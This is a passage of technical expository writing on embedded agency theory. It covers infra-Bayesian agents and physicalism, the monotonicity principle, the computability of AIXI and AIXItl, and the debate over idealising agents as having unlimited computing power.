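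In a simpler version of the algorithm, with regret of about $T^{2/3}$, the agent learns while assuming the worst. For each action, it keeps a set of average outcomes it considers possible, which starts out too small. It picks the action with the best worst-case outcome in its set and repeats it for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the set, the agent enlarges the set. Because the sets are too small, the agent overestimates what each action guarantees. Each block therefore either yields about as much reward as the agent expected or leads it to enlarge a set, which it needs to do only a few times.

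These guarantees cover a far smaller class than AIXI's. No choice in a bandit problem does permanent harm, since the same actions and hypothesis apply in every round. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalisations of their linear case are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for those generalisations unless P = NP. Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism an increasingly promising approach to agents with limited computing power because its researchers look for algorithms with provable properties. But he doubts that such an algorithm would be a good model of a superintelligence, which might have found better ones.

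### The cost of pessimism

An agent that always assumes the worst can still exploit a friendly world if one of its hypotheses describes what makes that world friendly. This matters because most of the world is not an adversary. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, write that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a good learner has low regret relative to each true one. Suppose the two-lever agent also has the hypothesis that the first lever yields 1 with probability exactly 0.7. If this is true, low regret requires an average reward of about 0.7, although the wider hypothesis guarantees only 0.4.

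In this example, Aryal and colleagues' agent has only the wide hypothesis, so it never switches to the first lever, however often that lever gives more reward. They consider this correct because an adversary could make the lever look attractive and then lower its chance of reward as soon as the agent pulls it.

Another of their experiments measures the benefits and drawbacks of such caution. One lever yields 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In risky worlds, the better lever sometimes yields −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents do.

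| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Infra-Bayesian choice protects against a badly wrong prior, but does no better than Bayesian choice with a correct one. Each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to regret. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian's median regret equals 99 such pulls, compared with one for the Bayesian.

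Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, six years after the theory appeared. It handles only small problems in which the situation never changes from one decision to the next, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. It makes the best choice in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts \$10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing \$1. The agent takes only the closed box if the predictor is more than 55% accurate. But it is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this does not test its ability to learn.

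### Hypotheses without an observer

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, describe a different problem with AIXI's hypotheses. Each hypothesis has to generate the agent's percepts, so it needs bridge rules as well as the laws of physics. These rules locate the agent in the world and translate physical states into percepts, such as the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

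Such hypotheses also allow short descriptions of some absurd ideas. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera, turning every pixel black. The hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all pixels are black takes only a few more bits than ordinary physics, because "all pixels are black" is a simple statement about percepts. The same condition would be extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles.

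Kosoy and Appel argue that extra bits can do much more harm when an agent has to learn by acting, in answer to the defence of AIXI that Solomonoff induction soon makes up for a few thousand of them. Describing an $n$-digit password takes a number of bits proportional to $n$, but finding it by trial and error takes time exponential in $n$. A rare wrong prediction can also be disastrous if it comes at a critical moment.

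A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from outside. It is a set of joint distributions over the physical history of the universe and a table that lists the output of every program in some finite collection. The agent's logical uncertainty is its uncertainty about what the table contains. The history and the table can be connected, for instance when the number on a screen is the output of a certain program.

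A calculation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if changing the program's output would change how the physical world looks. Suppose a lamp shines with probability 0.8 if a program's output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. Whatever the output, the probabilities that the lamp shines and that it stays dark are each at least 0.2. These minimums add up to 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 depends on the output. The bridge transform therefore gives a probability of at least 0.6 that the universe runs the program.

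This works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. In a comment on the 2021 paper, Kosoy explains that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

### How the agent finds itself

A physicalist agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers what its program would return after seeing one. If the physical world would differ depending on whether the program returned "raise the left hand" or "raise the right hand", the universe runs the program on that input. The agent can therefore expect to see the red room, even though no part of the hypothesis is reserved for its percepts.

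A physicalist agent considers only whether the universe runs its program on a given history, so the number of copies makes no difference. Reflective AIXI, by contrast, has to specify which of several similar agents it is. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy defends ignoring the number of copies by asking whether an AI running on two servers side by side counts as two copies, and whether it also counts as two on one computer that calculates every byte twice. She sees no clear place to draw the line.

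To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program follows that policy, and calculates the worst expected loss among them. It makes an exception for false memories: if someone runs the program on a history that the agent never lived through, the agent does not treat the result as its own choice. Otherwise it could not trust its memory, and so could not learn.

Losses depend only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. An agent that wants diamonds has to choose a theory of physics in which diamonds are well defined, and then prefers universes that run simulations of that physics with many diamonds in them. It does not distinguish a diamond from a perfect simulation of one. Because losses are defined this way, the agent can care about things it never observes, and its goal stays the same if it discovers new physics.

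Kosoy and Appel prove that if an agent is separate from its environment, their calculation gives the same expected loss as the ordinary one, provided nothing simulates the agent on other histories. But they see no obvious way to define a physicalist AIXI, since an incomputable agent has no source code to look for.

### The monotonicity problem

An agent using the bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it is not, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal another computation, perhaps at a scale below known physics. Since the agent chooses by the worst case, this limits the preferences it can have.

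Suppose an agent's loss is 10 if the universe runs a program that simulates someone suffering, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the agent does, its hypothesis allows that the program is running somewhere, so its worst-case loss is always 10 and it has no reason to prevent the suffering. If its loss is instead 10 unless a happy simulation is running, it can reduce its worst-case loss to 0 by running one. The agent can therefore act on a wish for a computation to run, but not on a wish for one not to run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

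For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must be the worst outcome, since its program then stops running. Designers can't change this by rescaling the rewards, as they can with AIXI. An extra copy of such an agent can never make things worse, because Kosoy and Appel define the loss by the copy that fares best. But most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the theory.

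Kosoy and Appel suggest four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, so a theory of their values may need something more.
- The formalism is wrong.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death may really be a belief in something after it.
- The principle is correct, however strange it seems.

They also argue that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's values would usually act well. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something worse, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. A more worrying case is an AI that serves several users by creating a separate world for each. It might ignore that one user's world contains atrocities against another.

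*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025), with mathematics by Kosoy, removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new version starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little computation as the hypothesis allows. An agent using it can therefore conclude that a program is not running, and can try to prevent a computation.

A drawback of the change is that better information can add a possibility that the agent had excluded, which could not happen with the old transform. Suppose a program's output is either 1 or 2, and the physical world has only one possible state. The new transform implies that the program is not running if the agent knows nothing about the output, but that it is running if the agent knows the output is 1. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning.

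Nobody has shown whether it does, because physicalist agents still have no learning theory. Kosoy told Filan that she expected a simple guarantee that if a harmless experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent will do as well as if it had known from the start. The 2021 paper did not prove this, and *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* still lists the lack of such results as the biggest gap in the theory. The most developed application so far is to physics, where *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works through several examples of which computations a quantum world runs, but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

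## Whether unlimited computing power is a fair idealisation

Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and MUPI's agents all keep one of AIXI's failures, the assumption of unlimited computation. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One can study embedding first and add computing limits later if the two are separate difficulties, but if the limits are part of what embedding means, a theory without them omits the main problem.

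### Whether an embedded agent must be small

Demski and Garrabrant count being smaller than the world as part of being embedded in it. An embedded agent can't store a detailed model of the world, let alone a model of every way the world might be, so all its hypotheses may be false. Bayesian prediction still offers some protection, because the agent's total surprise exceeds that of its best hypothesis by at most a fixed amount. But its beliefs may never settle. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time, and starts out thinking them equally likely. After ten more heads than tails, it considers the 60% hypothesis about 58 times as likely as the other, and after ten more tails than heads, the reverse. Tosses of a fair coin will reach both leads again and again, so the agent keeps changing its mind.

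Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than its world, which no real agent can do even approximately. They see the same limitation in agents with reflective oracles, which still know all the consequences of their beliefs. They do not object to AIXI being impractical, and they compare themselves to a theorist whose abstract model nobody could run, but which explains something that also matters for programs people can run.

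Wyeth thinks that some problems of embedding are unrelated to computing limits. Radiation can flip bits in a robot's computer no matter how fast the computer is, and he puts some evidential and anthropic reasoning in the same group. He adds that a complete theory would have to identify something like the best program for a given machine, which is the aim of bounded optimality, and so would amount to a theory of how to design a superintelligence. He therefore starts with a question he hopes is easier: how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act.

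The forum critic nostalgebraist argued in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* that taking embedding seriously would make theories like AIXI irrelevant. AIXI defines good behaviour through a search over all computable strategies, but an agent in the world can run only one of them. nostalgebraist compared AIXI's search to choosing chess moves by consulting every possible player and weighting their moves by past performance. A strong player may make the same moves without following that rule, even approximately.

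When another user cited the results on reflective oracles, nostalgebraist agreed that reflective AIXI is embedded in an important sense, since it can be optimal in a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself. By this standard, Demski and Garrabrant are wrong to say that embedded agents must be non-Bayesian and have limited resources. But the disagreement is also about which agents a theory of rationality covers. It may apply only to agents as powerful as the ones it describes, or to agents of any power. The theory of reflective AIXI explains why reflective AIXI is well designed, but it can't be used to judge whether a real robot is well designed.

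### The Heating Up game

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) calls his example of the overheating computer the Heating Up game. The agent can take one prize from a box for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten for a reward of 10. To crack it, the agent must reverse a hash, a function that is easy to calculate but very hard to invert. If the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0.

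The environments in AIXI's class respond only to actions, so none of them describes this game. An agent that has the solution stored in memory and one that has to search for it before acting both take the same action, so every environment in the class responds to both in the same way. In the game, the first agent gets 10 and the second may get nothing.

Wyeth replies that a physical approximation of AIXI could learn about this danger. Suppose, for example, that the search takes 60 minutes, the box destroys its prizes after 20 minutes of continuous computing, and a ten-minute rest cools the machine. If "compute" and "rest" are among the agent's actions, the game becomes an ordinary environment. After losing some prizes, the agent can learn to search in four 15-minute blocks separated by rests. If the agent does not control its computations, Wyeth considers the game unfair, although the agent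 could still learn to predict that it will overheat.

This reply covers the computations that an agent chooses as actions, but the agent also has to compute in order to choose. If deciding when to rest heats up the machine, the original problem returns. Designers could turn those calculations into actions too, but then another process would have to select them. Wyeth accepts that the details depend on which part of the system counts as an approximation of AIXI. The theory still assumes that computation within that part uses no resources.

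### Calculators and scratchpads

AIXI itself would never run the search, because it already knows the answer. Wyeth credits Demski with the general form of this point, the scratchpad problem. An agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to use a calculator, work things out on paper or consider which calculation is worth its time.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is in the left-hand box if the tenth digit of the product of two long numbers is even, and in the right-hand box otherwise. The agent can pay 0.1 to use a calculator. An agent that can't do the multiplication in time expects 0.5 without the calculator and 0.9 with it. AIXI can do the multiplication itself, so it gets 1 without the calculator and 0.9 with it. It might test an unfamiliar device to learn what it does, but once it knows that the device multiplies correctly, it can predict every result. AIXI is therefore a poor guide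 to how much a calculator is worth to an agent that needs one.

Wyeth tried to get around this by imagining an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a reasoner with limited computing power. He concluded that AIXI's computing power is too great for this arrangement to be interesting. In the example, AIXI would use a single bit to tell the reasoner which box to open, rather than advise it to use the calculator. Wyeth no longer believes the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computation, though he thinks studying AIXI's approximations may help.

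*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a quantity that does reflect the value of such aids. It is the amount of additional input an agent needs to reach a given standard of performance on a task within a given budget of work, where work includes reading observations, selecting computations and updating beliefs. In the example, an agent with a few seconds needs one extra bit to be sure of the prize, while an agent with enough time needs none. AIXI has no limit on its work, so input that only saves work has no value to it.

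### How far AIXI is from computable

Real agents might still approximate AIXI's choices even if AIXI gives no advice about using limited resources, but this depends on how incomputable AIXI is. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. If AIXI were computable, its hypothesis class would include an environment that calculates AIXI's policy, gives no reward while the agent follows it, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so its expected reward in this environment would fall towards zero. But if the environment has a prior weight of 1/1000, departing from the policy is always worth at least 1/1000 of the maximum. AIXI would therefore eventually prefer to depart from its own policy, which is a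 contradiction.

The degree of incomputability depends on how one defines expected reward. Hutter's older definition counts only rewards in futures that continue forever. Suppose one action yields a reward of 1 and ends the world, and another yields 0.01, after which the world continues without further reward. An agent using this definition takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter proved that, for some universal machines, this agent's policy is not limit computable, and not every close approximation to it is either.

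The paper recommends a newer definition of AIXI that counts all rewards. Its abstract says that AIXI is not limit computable, but its theorems do not rule out that the exact policy under this definition is limit computable. They show only that this policy is not computable and is at most one level harder than limit computable.

Ties make the exact policy difficult to compute. Suppose lever A is worth exactly 0.4, and a program's estimates for lever B are 0.39, 0.41, 0.399, 0.401 and so on. If the program always recommends the lever with the higher estimate, it never stops switching. If it switches only when the other lever is ahead by at least 0.05, it eventually settles on a lever that is at most slightly worse than the best. Nearly optimal versions of AIXI are therefore limit computable. They are still not computable in general, because for some universal machines they would have to solve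 the halting problem.

| Agent | Optimal policy | Nearly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, older definition | Not limit computable for some universal machines | Not limit computable for some universal machines |
| AIXI, newer definition | Not computable; at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
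| Reflective AIXI with a limit-computable oracle | Limit computable | Limit computable |

Reflective AIXI lets its oracle break ties, so its exact policy can be limit computable. But a limit-computable policy yields only provisional answers, whose precision Wyeth and colleagues describe as "arbitrary but unknown". The halting problem, for example, is limit computable. A program can run another program and output "it never halts" until the other program halts, then change its output to "it halts". The output is eventually right for every program, but after a billion steps "it never halts" may still be wrong, and no general method can determine how much longer to wait. Limit computability therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent with a deadline will choose a good action. Two reflective agents that stop their searches at different stages may also use different provisional oracles, although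 the theorems about games require a shared one.

### A bounded version of AIXI

AIXItl is a computable approximation of AIXI that considers only environments whose programs have limited length $l$ and run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Soares argues that such an agent assigns probability zero to its own existence. Suppose 50 programs are short enough and $t$ is 1,000. Running them all can take 50,000 steps per cycle, so a world that computes this agent needs at least 50,000 steps too, but each of the agent's hypotheses is limited to 1,000. Raising $t$ to 50,000 does not help, because the agent may then need 2.5 million steps.

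AIXItl is computable, unlike AIXI, but it is still missing from its own hypothesis class. It can still make good predictions, because its hypotheses take its actions as inputs and so can leave out the computer that chooses them. If nothing else in the world requires as much computation as that computer, one of its hypotheses may be accurate. But AIXItl cannot fully simulate a second AIXItl with the same limits, or its own hardware at work.

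AIXItl also cannot use a hypothesis it cannot run in full. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. AIXItl would have to exclude that hypothesis, however good the rough predictions were.

Connecting AIXItl's output to its own program would let it rewrite itself, but it would start with no model of what rewriting does. Its first attempt would probably leave a program that does nothing useful.

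### A theory of nothing

If the universe has limited computing power, every agent in it does too, so a theory of unbounded embedded agents may describe nothing that could exist. Wyeth raises this worry himself and calls the possible result a "theory of nothing". One answer is to treat the unbounded agent as the limit of agents with more and more computing power, but he notes this limit may depend on how fast the agent's computing power grows relative to the world's.

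The Heating Up game has such a limit. Suppose each generation of the agent's hardware produces half as much heat per step of computation. If the hash stays the same, the heat from cracking it shrinks towards zero, and the agent can eventually take all ten prizes. If the box's designers double the number of steps needed to crack it with each generation, the heat stays the same, so an agent that overheats at the start always will and should take the single prize. The agent's computing power grows without bound in both cases, but the best reward approaches 10 in the first and stays at 1 in the second.

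The same thing happens in Matching Pennies between two deterministic programs that know each other's code. If one player always has enough extra computing time to simulate the other, it wins every round. If they are evenly matched, neither can finish simulating the other, and the reflective-oracle solution, in which each tosses a fair coin, is a plausible limit.

AIXI corresponds to an agent whose computing power outgrows that of everything around it, while reflective AIXI corresponds to agents whose computing power grows together. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others of similar or lower intelligence. But in games with several equilibria, even if the agents' computing power grows equally, the outcome in the limit may still depend on how they resolve their predictions of each other.

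Some conclusions do not depend on relative growth. The clean-up robot in Alexander's example should avoid the radioactive room at every level of computing power, unless the extra power also helps it correct its errors. An agent and its exact copy always have equal computing power, so the question of whether they should cooperate remains even as that power grows without limit. These cases support Wyeth's decision to study unbounded agents first.

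Demski and Garrabrant mainly consider a world that is always larger than the agent. Giving both the agent and its world more computing power does not bring the agent any closer to AIXI or reflective AIXI, because the world still contains calculations the agent can't finish. Logical induction addresses this case directly, although its algorithm needs far more time than the traders it defeats.
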